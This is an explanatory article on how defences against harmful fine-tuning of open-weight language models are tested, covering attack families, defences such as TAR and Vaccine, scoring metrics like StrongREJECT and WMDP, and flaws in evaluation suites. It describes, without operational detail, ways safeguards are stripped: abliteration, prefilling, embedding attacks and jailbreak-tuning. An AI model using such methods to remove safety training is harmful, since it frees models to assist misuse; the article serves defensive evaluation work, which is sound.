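# How defences against harmful fine-tuning are tested across many attacks

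## Harmful fine-tuning and the defences that are put to the test

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast amount of text, which gives it its knowledge and command of language. Safety training, or alignment, then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of examples. Firms commonly use it to adapt a model to their own documents, and researchers use it to adapt a model to a new language.

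Harmful fine-tuning is further training that, deliberately or accidentally, makes a model comply with harmful requests. It is one form of tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing and generating text) that weakens its safeguards. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter them. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and the strength of the evidence for each depends on the attacks used to test it.

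### Why fine-tuning undoes refusal

Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. An attacker therefore seldom has to teach a model anything. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning often just removes the model's refusals, and even in specialised domains ordinary models show some harmful ability before anyone fine-tunes them.

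Refusal also seems shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers several explanations from earlier work. Alignment acts mainly on the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer and depends on a small fraction of the weights. Pretraining also involves far more data than safety training, so a fine-tuned model tends to move back towards its pretrained behaviour, an effect researchers call elasticity.

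*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights, on just ten harmful examples and tracked the directions in its activations associated with refusal. As training went on, harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the model answered more of the harmful requests. The paper concludes that general forgetting alone does not adequately explain this change, because the training damages a particular structure.

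In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the loss of safety in terms of what the model learns. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment-classification task with a varying share of harmful examples. As that share grew, the model's answers became more harmful, but its accuracy on the task hardly changed, so a customer who checked only the task would have noticed nothing. The model got worse at reproducing the refusals it had learned and better at producing harmful answers, including answers to questions that were not in the training data.

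Training on harmless data can do some of the same damage, but how much depends on the data. In the survey's experiment, training on the sentiment task alone left harmfulness almost unchanged, but several of the studies it reviews found that ordinary instruction data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that harmful and harmless training can cause the same shift from refusing to complying, although ordinary harmless data had only a modest effect in their tests.

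### Who controls the model

Harmful fine-tuning happens in two different settings. In the first, a company such as OpenAI runs a fine-tuning service. Customers upload examples, the company trains its own model on them, and customers use the result through the company's interface. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the customer controls only the data. The company chooses the training method and its settings, may screen or alter the data, and keeps the weights. Some customers attack on purpose, and Huang and colleagues include the case of one who wants to get the company into legal trouble by making its model misbehave. They think it is more common for a careless customer to upload data containing harmful examples that nobody noticed.

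When a model's weights are open, an attacker can have their own copy of the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a shared benchmark for defences, assumes full access to weights and activations and measures the worst damage that any attack in its collection can do. It counts an attack as successful only if the model complies more often and keeps most of its general ability, or utility, since a model without it is of little use to anyone.

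Developers have little control over an open-weight model after they release it. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that came with it, and the developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month at the time of their review.

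They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, a defence can only make the attack more expensive, and it is unclear by how much, since thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder for an attacker to get, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning act at one of three stages:

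- Alignment stage. The developer builds the defence into the model before release, and it must survive whatever anyone does later.
- Fine-tuning stage. The company changes the customer's training run. It can hold the weights close to the original, mix in examples of refusal, change the standing instructions that the model receives, or filter the data. Filters leak: one moderation model that Huang and colleagues evaluated let through 7.71% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones.
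- Post-tuning stage. The company repairs the model afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), for instance, transfers the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one.

Defences at the fine-tuning and post-tuning stages require a company that controls the training. Nobody can make a person who has downloaded a model limit the training or repair the model afterwards, which is why Hossain and colleagues concentrate on alignment-stage defences. The survey adds a fourth stage, pretraining, when developers can filter the text that a model learns from. This filtering also happens before release, so it can be used for open-weight models.

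### The attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work on the same part of the model in the same way. Attacks in the most direct family train the model on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights, which needs far less computing power, so more people can carry out the attack.

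Several variants change only the training data. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless text to simulate a developer who adapts a model in good faith and accidentally erodes its safeguards. Jailbreak-tuning uses harmful examples with a jailbreak-style framing, so that the model learns to comply when it sees that framing. Its inventors hid a small share of such examples among harmless ones to pass a company's filters, but Hossain and colleagues use only harmful examples because an attacker with open weights has no filters to pass. Fine-tuning in another language relies on a model's safety behaviour being largely shared across languages, so that harmful training in French, for example, also weakens refusal in English.

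Other attacks do not train the weights. Abliteration finds the internal direction linked to refusal and edits the weights to remove it. An embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for numerical inputs, corresponding to no real words, that push the model's internal state towards a harmful answer. Because refusals tend to come in the opening words, prefilling writes the start of the model's answer so that it continues instead of refusing. Prompt jailbreaks change only the wording of the request and also work on closed models. These tests use them mainly to check whether prompts alone can still draw harmful answers from a model defended against tampering.

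The range of attack families matters because, according to Kuo and colleagues, defences against fine-tuning tend to assume that the attacker teaches the model new harmful behaviour. If the model already has the harmful knowledge, an attacker may be able to draw it out without this training. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by abliterating a model and then prefilling its answers.

### How the defences work

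To compare the defences, let $w$ be the model's weights. Training lowers a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on refusals of harmful requests and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful answers to such requests. A safe model has a low $f$ and a high $h$. One step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights from $w$ to $w - \alpha\nabla h(w)$, where $\nabla h(w)$ is the gradient, the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The formulas below follow Huang and colleagues, except for the one that defines SEAM.

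TAR (tampering attack resistance) rehearses the attack during safety training. In simplified form it minimises

$$\tilde f(w) - \lambda\, h\big(w - \alpha\nabla h(w)\big),$$

where $\tilde f$ is a loss on harmless material that protects general ability and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term asks for weights at which harmful answers are still unlikely *after* the simulated attack. The original code simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning at a time, where the formula shows one.

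Booster also looks one step ahead, but at the size of the change. It minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right],$$

and the bracket is simply the amount by which one harmful step would lower the harmful loss. TAR tries to leave the attacker in a bad place, while Booster tries to slow the attacker's progress.

Vaccine needs no harmful answers at all. It starts from the observation that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's activations drift, and trains the model to keep refusing under the worst drift of a limited size:

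$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} f_\epsilon(w),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a disturbance added to the activations and $\rho$ its largest permitted size. T-Vaccine (targeted Vaccine) applies the disturbance only to the layers that matter for safety, because disturbing every layer alike costs extra computation and can even weaken the defence.

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which has the same mathematical form as Vaccine, searches for perturbations of the activations that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite them. The survey classes LAT as post-tuning repair, but Hossain and colleagues test a model that was trained with LAT before fine-tuning. The survey's categories describe when a method is applied, and some methods can be applied at more than one stage.

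Another group of defences changes how a model represents harmful material internally. RepNoise (representation noising) minimises

$$f(w) - \lambda h(w) + \mu g(w),$$

in which $g$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and $\mu$ is a second balancing constant. Training thus makes harmful answers unlikely and scrambles the internal information from which an attacker could rebuild them. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breakers, disrupts the internal processes that lead to harmful output. It diverts the activations away from their usual course, so that the model breaks off or produces something useless. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends this idea by pulling the representations of different harmful prompts close together, which leaves the model too little detail to answer any one of them well. CRL's inventors meant it for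 attacks through prompts and embeddings, so a test against fine-tuning asks more of it than they promised.

SEAM and SDD take a different line and try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. If $b(w)$ is the loss on ordinary harmless tasks, SEAM minimises the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(\nabla h(w), \nabla b(w)\big),$$

which turns the two gradients against each other: a step that makes harmful answers more likely then makes the model worse at everything else. Kuo and colleagues explain that SEAM adds a term that pushes the model away from harmful answers, and preserves its usefulness by training on refusals. SDD (self-degraded defence) trains the model to meet harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant answers. An attacker who later trains those answers away is supposed to lose general ability along with them.

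### Preserving refusal or removing knowledge

These defences differ in what they leave in the model for an attacker to exploit. TAR (as Kuo and colleagues train it), Booster, Vaccine, T-Vaccine and LAT all try to make refusal last through fine-tuning, but they leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. RepNoise tries to erase that knowledge. Self-degrading models are meant to become less useful if fine-tuning weakens their refusal.

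Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model, have turned out to hide it instead. A surer approach is to filter the pretraining data, removing documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. Fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge to uncover, and an attacker must supply what is missing. The framework ranks this filtering among the most durable defences.

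Filtering has clear limits, though. Casper and colleagues report that it works best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It does much less for general tendencies such as toxicity or the readiness to refuse, which makes sense because a tendency to comply is not a fact that can be removed from the training data. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. One pipeline used less than 1% of the training run's computing power but threw out many harmless documents, and the filtering that OpenAI tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also still use dangerous material that a user supplies, such as a textbook chapter.

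To test a defence that preserves refusal, the tester checks whether the attacked model complies with harmful requests. If the defence removes knowledge instead, the tester has to check the quality of the model's answers, because a model that complies may still lack the knowledge to give correct instructions. Hossain and colleagues test only defences based on refusal, although their software could also test those that remove knowledge.

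### Who relies on the tests

Developers who plan to publish weights have the most to lose from a bad test, because they cannot withdraw a release. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Under the framework, developers must test a model's worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning before open release. The framework sorts models into three zones of risk. In the middle zone, the developer of a closed model can rely on identity checks, filters and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model must consider whether the safety training will survive further training. The framework recommends wide margins of uncertainty for this assessment, since poor evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

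According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing by developers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Companies that run fine-tuning services also need evidence from such testing, to know how much a defence inside the model adds to the controls they already have.

Developers of open-weight models rarely report training them to resist harmful fine-tuning or testing whether they do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Six reports at least mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only gpt-oss had published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release, which OpenAI described in a separate paper.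 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with such tests. They add that developers may have taken measures they did not report.

That finding covers releases from 2025. The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, names no later developer that has published such tests, and it still cites OpenAI's study of gpt-oss for fine-tuning towards biological and cyber misuse. It is not a survey of releases, so another developer may have published such tests since. It does record a change in how Z.AI releases its models. The company's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and released the model in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, broader access followed, and the company released the full weights only once the safety evaluations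 were complete. The framework, which Z.AI co-wrote, does not specify whether those evaluations included fine-tuning attacks.

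## How one attacked model becomes one cell of a heatmap

Studies that test defences against many attacks often lay out the results as a heatmap, a table whose cells are coloured by value. In TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, each column is a model, each row is an attack, and each cell gives the harm that one attack produced in one model. Filling a cell takes seven steps:

1. Apply the defence to a model, or download a model that its developers have already defended.
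2. Attack the model 40 times, with different settings each time.
3. Ask each attacked copy a fixed set of harmful questions, separate from the attack's training data.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, score the answers.
5. Measure each copy's utility on harmless questions.
6. Discard the copies that lost too much utility, and take the highest harm score among the rest.
7. Colour the cell, with darker shades for more harm.

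The embedding attack is an exception at the second step. One run uses seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues ran it with a single setting taken from earlier work.

### Attack success rate

The simplest measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks through prompts, define it for a harmful behaviour $y$ as

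$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test prompts, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer to one of them, $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 60 of 100 answers count as harmful, the ASR is 60%. In a fine-tuning test the attack has already changed the weights, so the prompts can be plain requests.

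The formula leaves the choice of judge and the value of $T$ open. Many early judges were simple programs that searched the answer for stock refusal phrases. With such judges, Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of $T$ alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different values. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 tokens and uses a language model trained for the purpose as its main judge.

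That judge counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is wrong, so malicious code that would not run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. It works well for testing whether a model still refuses harmful requests, but less well for testing whether an attacked model is dangerous, because the attack may have damaged the model's abilities too.

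Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. The share of requests answered in at least one of several attempts is a different quantity from the share answered in a single attempt. If a single attempt works 5% of the time, at least one of 50 independent attempts will work about 92% of the time, with no change in the model. The paper covers prompt attacks, not attacks on the weights, but the same problem arises when one study tries 40 settings of an attack and another tries one.

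### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to replace success rates they considered inflated. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues re-ran that paper's showcase example, the model did not refuse, but its answers contained nothing an attacker could use. Many judges at the time would have counted those answers as successes because they checked only whether the model refused.

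StrongREJECT has two parts, a set of 313 forbidden questions and a judge. The questions cover six kinds of harm, and all have answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. The judge is a language model with written scoring instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

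$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Suppose someone asks an attacked model for a phishing email and it writes a polished one that lacks a few details. The judge might record no refusal, 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. These ratings rescale to 0.75 and 1, so the answer scores their average, 0.875. A vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3 would score 0.375. A refusal scores 0 whatever the other ratings are. Souly and colleagues added that rule because a model that answers an irrelevant question can still seem specific and convincing.

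A cell shows the average score over all the questions, so models that behave differently can get the same value. A model that still refuses half the questions and scores 0.9 on the rest averages 0.45, and so can a model that refuses none and gives mediocre answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the three parts of the score separately. They found that the smallest models in one family scored lower after attacks mostly because their answers were worse, since they refused about as often as the larger ones.

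The score also does not show that an answer is correct. A judge without enough expertise may rate a fluent answer as specific and convincing even if it contains a fatal technical mistake.

### How reliable the judges are

To check their StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT and 0.013 for the HarmBench judge.

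*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much less encouraging. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of prompt attack, and found that four common judges, including the HarmBench judge, did only slightly better than chance on average.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second study labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over a whole test should be higher than the study reported. But a dark cell consists mostly of flagged answers, so errors among them still matter. Only the first study included a model, Dolphin, whose safeguards someone had trained away. On Dolphin's answers alone, the StrongREJECT judge still ranked the prompt attacks much as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.84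 (1 would be perfect agreement). That is encouraging for tests of fine-tuning, although it comes from a single model.

Judges can also report too little compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found this in all the small judges it tested, which had seven to nine billion weights. On one set of answers they found no compliance, while larger judges and people found plenty. The small judges still passed the usual checks of consistency and overall agreement. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges on the same answers and found only moderate agreement between any two, so it reports its results under more than one judge.

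In TamperBench, scores depend on the judge. One version of StrongREJECT gives the scoring instructions to a large commercial model, and the other runs a small model trained to imitate the large model's scores. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second. This gap is larger than many improvements a defence might claim, so cells are comparable only when the same judge scored them.

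### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Defences that remove knowledge need a different test, usually the one introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version in the ICML proceedings has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, such as a precursor or a component of it, so that the test does not publish dangerous information.

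Each WMDP question has four options, labelled A to D. The tester records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so there is no written answer to judge and little opportunity for the model to refuse. A chat model that has not been attacked can refuse every StrongREJECT question and still do well on WMDP, because it has the knowledge that WMDP tests. Harmful fine-tuning may raise that model's StrongREJECT score a great deal while barely changing its WMDP score.

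Guessing earns 25%, so zero knowledge does not give a score of zero. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, and the model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Corrected for guessing with this formula, its accuracy fell from 54% to about 6%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

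A model can score above the 25% floor without knowing any biology, because some questions give their answers away. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a model that always chose it would score 42%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered pretraining data, showed three models the options without the questions. All three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the biology set. The study removed these and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. On the original set, a score somewhat above 25% after an attack may reflect good test-taking rather than recovered knowledge.

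Li and colleagues also caution that while a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. For a defence that removes knowledge, the most informative comparison is between the model's scores before and after the attack. A large rise suggests that the knowledge was still in the model or that the attacker's data put it back.

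### Choosing the attacker's best setting

The attacked copies also need a utility score. TamperBench uses 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. Hossain and colleagues then apply a utility bound, counting a trial only if the model loses no more than 10% of its pre-attack score.

Take a model with a utility of 0.45 before the attack. The loss is relative, so the floor is $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$. (A loss of ten percentage points would put it at 0.35.) Suppose that four trials of an attack give these invented results:

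| Trial | Harm | Utility | Relative loss of utility | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.18 | 60% | No |
| B | 0.84 | 0.41 | 9% | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.44 | 2% | Yes |
| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0% | Yes |

Trial A drops out, B has the highest harm score of the other three, and the cell reads 0.84.

Without the bound, the cell would show 0.90 for a model that has lost most of its ability. Something similar happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful trial of full-parameter fine-tuning regardless of utility, the model from that trial scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The judge still rated its answers as harmful, but the model probably could not help anyone with a difficult task.

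The 10% bound is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues accept that not every attacker needs to preserve utility. Someone who wants abusive messages may not care how well the model answers university-level questions. In the example, a 5% bound would raise the floor to 0.4275, exclude trial B and lower the cell to 0.80. Even under the 10% bound, trial B clears the floor by only 0.005, or about three questions out of 560.

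The bound depends on the utility of the *defended* model, so a defence that makes the model less useful also lowers the bound. If the defence reduced utility from 0.45 to 0.30, attacked copies would need only 0.27 to count. A reader therefore has to check separately how much utility the defence removed, since a pale cell may belong to a model that was not very useful even before the attack.

### Why the best trial reads too high

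Taking the maximum makes sense because a real attacker would also keep the best result. But the procedure chooses a trial by its StrongREJECT score and then reports that same score, which biases the cell upwards because some of the winning trial's lead will be luck.

The possible size of this effect depends on the number of questions. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 questions are enough to measure a score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence in the worst case. Suppose that all 40 trials have a true harm of 0.80, with independent measurement errors as large as that score permits. The highest of the 40 measured scores would then be about 0.85 on average. In practice the trials share the same questions and differ in true strength, so the bias from luck is probably smaller.

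The judge's mistakes add to this, because a search that tries many settings will favour any that happen to produce answers the judge overrates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same effect with Best-of-N, a prompt attack. Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, so false positives accumulate. A search of forty trials has far fewer chances to select for such mistakes, but Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their score stays reliable when someone optimises against it.

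The remedy is to choose the trial on one set of questions and report its score on another, preferably with a second judge. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues split the 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for the final test. They warn that scoring a method on the metric it optimised can lead to substantial gaming.

The cell can also understate the possible damage, because forty trials cannot cover every attack and an attacker with more time or better data might do more. It is best read as a slight overestimate of the damage done by the strongest attack the testers found. The testers don't know how far that falls short of the damage the worst possible attack would do.

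### Reading the whole heatmap

HarmBench is the precedent for tables of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the attacks they compared, so nobody could say which attack was strongest. They ran 18 attacks against 33 models under one set of rules. All 18 use text or image inputs and leave the model's weights unchanged. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack.

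HarmBench also showed why a defence needs to be tested on more than one row. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. GCG-type attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. Averaged over all the attacks, though, the success rate was lower against the Llama model. The new defence helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG.

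The invented heatmap below uses the cell from the worked example and shows how to read a tampering test.

| Attack | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Embedding attack | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| **Average, malicious attacks** | **0.80** | **0.60** |
| **Worst case** | **0.88** | **0.82** |

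Each column shows which attacks a model is weak against, and each row shows whether a defence helps against a given attack. Here the defence halves the harm from LoRA fine-tuning and does almost nothing against jailbreak-tuning. The row without an attack shows how harmful each model was before tampering. If a model was already harmful, the dark cells in its column are little evidence of what tampering did.

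The bottom rows condense each column. If $s_{a,m}$ is the cell for attack $a$ and model $m$, the two summaries are

$$\text{average}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s_{a,m}, \qquad \text{worst case}_m = \max_{a} s_{a,m}.$$

TamperBench averages over the set $A$ of malicious attacks but takes the maximum over all attacks, including benign ones. The maximum matters most to a developer who is about to release weights, since an attacker can choose the attack. Hossain and colleagues read the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do, but it depends on which attacks the testers included. Three of TamperBench's nine attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, so a defence against that technique would improve the average more than its share of real attacks might justify. The average and the maximum can also rank the same models differently.

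Neither summary shows how much training an attack needed. Measures over time, such as the tamper resistance integral, are meant to capture this.

### Whether other metrics agree

A heatmap of StrongREJECT scores would be of limited use if another harm metric gave different results. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 model-attack pairs (six models and eight attacks). For each pair, they measured how much the attack changed each metric. They then calculated rank correlations between the metrics, which are 1 when two metrics order the pairs identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

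| Change in StrongREJECT score compared with change in | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (100 harmful behaviours) | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap (help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks) | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval (violations of companies' usage policies) | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro (utility) | -0.39 |

The harm metrics identify broadly the same attacks as the most damaging, but they differ too much to show which of two defences is better when the difference is small. The 48 pairs come from only six models, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent tests would.

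Utility tests agree fairly well when the loss is large. In the 28 pairs where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. That supports using one utility test for the bound. WMDP scores also moved with MMLU-Pro scores, as expected of a knowledge test, but changed less.

Hossain and colleagues describe changes in harm and utility as largely independent. The correlation between the two is weak (-0.39), but it suggests that the attacks that raise harm most also tend to reduce utility more. Neither score can replace the other, so a cell that shows only the harm score relies on the bound to exclude broken models.

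## Tests run by the authors of a defence

The people who invent a defence usually provide the first evidence for it. They choose the attacks and the judge, and they prepare the rival defences. Each paper has its own attack suite, and the suites vary greatly in size. One defence from 2026 was tested against a single kind of attack, scored on ten prompts, while another paper from the same period lists 52 attacks.

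Researchers who develop a defence are well placed to test it. They know how it works, so they can aim attacks at its weak points, and they can switch off one component at a time, keeping everything else the same. If they report that an attack broke their defence, there is little reason to doubt it. A good result is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that they did not try the right attack or that they set up the competing defences badly.

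### The 26 attacks on TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training, and tested it against far more attacks than was usual at the time. In their main experiments, they trained three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to lose hazardous knowledge in one field (biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity), and then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. They measured the attacks' success by accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

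The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model but only 24 on each of the other two, because it could not obtain an equally good unseen dataset for their subjects. Attacks ran for 500 steps by default, nearly eight times the 64 steps that TAR simulates during training. The team ran each attack three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The 26 biosecurity attacks use four kinds of training data:

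| Training data | Attacks | Did TAR rehearse with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text from the Pile, a large public text collection | 20 | Yes |
| Harmless text only | 2 | Only as part of a two-stage attack |
| Biology text and harmless text, in two stages | 2 | Yes, in the opposite order |
| Hazardous biology text held back from TAR's training | 2 | No |

The 20 attacks on the Pile text differ in optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), learning rate (which scales those changes), learning-rate schedule and number of examples per step. Two use LoRA and the rest change all the weights. The paper also lists the number of steps as a setting that varied, but all 26 of its biosecurity attacks run for 500 steps.

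On average, TAR did much better than the other defences:

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP after attacks, best rival in the main comparison | WMDP after attacks, TAR | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

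The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, before any attack. TAR lowered this accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a model that people are supposed to use.

Tamirisa and colleagues also present a heatmap of the individual attacks. They describe TAR's scores as close to chance for nearly all of them, but report uneven resistance to LoRA-type attacks and to some learning rates not used in training. They attribute both weaknesses to the narrow range of attacks used in TAR's training, all of which change every weight and use one of two learning rates. The only other learning rate in the biosecurity list is a tenth of the lower of these two. The list includes no rate above the higher one, so the suite does not test what a more aggressive attacker would achieve.

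Such weaknesses are hard to detect from an average. The mean would still be 35.2% if five of the 26 attacks restored the knowledge completely, to 70.5%, and the other 21 left the model at about 27%.

A low WMDP score after an attack can also mean that the model has stopped working. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept hazardous accuracy low, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's responsibility. But the loss of accuracy also affects an honest user whose data happen to contain some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean economics text did not cause this loss. It raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points.

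There is much less evidence that TAR protects *refusal*. It comes from five attacks, all of which changed every weight and trained on the same 541 harmful conversations. After the attacks, the average ASR was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, TAR's model was more harmful than the ordinary one, with an ASR of 31.4% against 14.7%.

### Number and variety

The 26 attacks in the biosecurity list are less varied than their number suggests, because they form 13 pairs of near-duplicates. In 12 pairs, the second attack is the first with the learning rate doubled. In the last pair, the only difference is a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. All 26 belong to one attack family, fine-tuning.

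The suite may also be less varied than it looks. Four attacks use Adadelta or gradient descent with momentum, which usually need far larger learning rates than AdamW, the standard optimiser. The suite gives them the same rates as AdamW, so these attacks may have barely changed the model's weights. Two more attacks train only on harmless text. All six count as much in the average as the most dangerous attack.

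A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much near-duplicates matter. If the results of any two attacks have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ attacks tell us as much about the average attack as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 26 attacks and a correlation of 0.5, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2. The paper reports no correlations, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but attacks that share their data and differ by a factor of two in one setting probably give similar results.

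TAR's average, like TamperBench's, depends on the mix of attacks. Two of the 26 attacks use LoRA. If both had raised the model's score from 28.1%, its level before any attack, to the undefended model's 70.5%, the average would have risen by only 3.3 points. Yet LoRA may be the obvious way to fine-tune the model for someone with a single graphics card.

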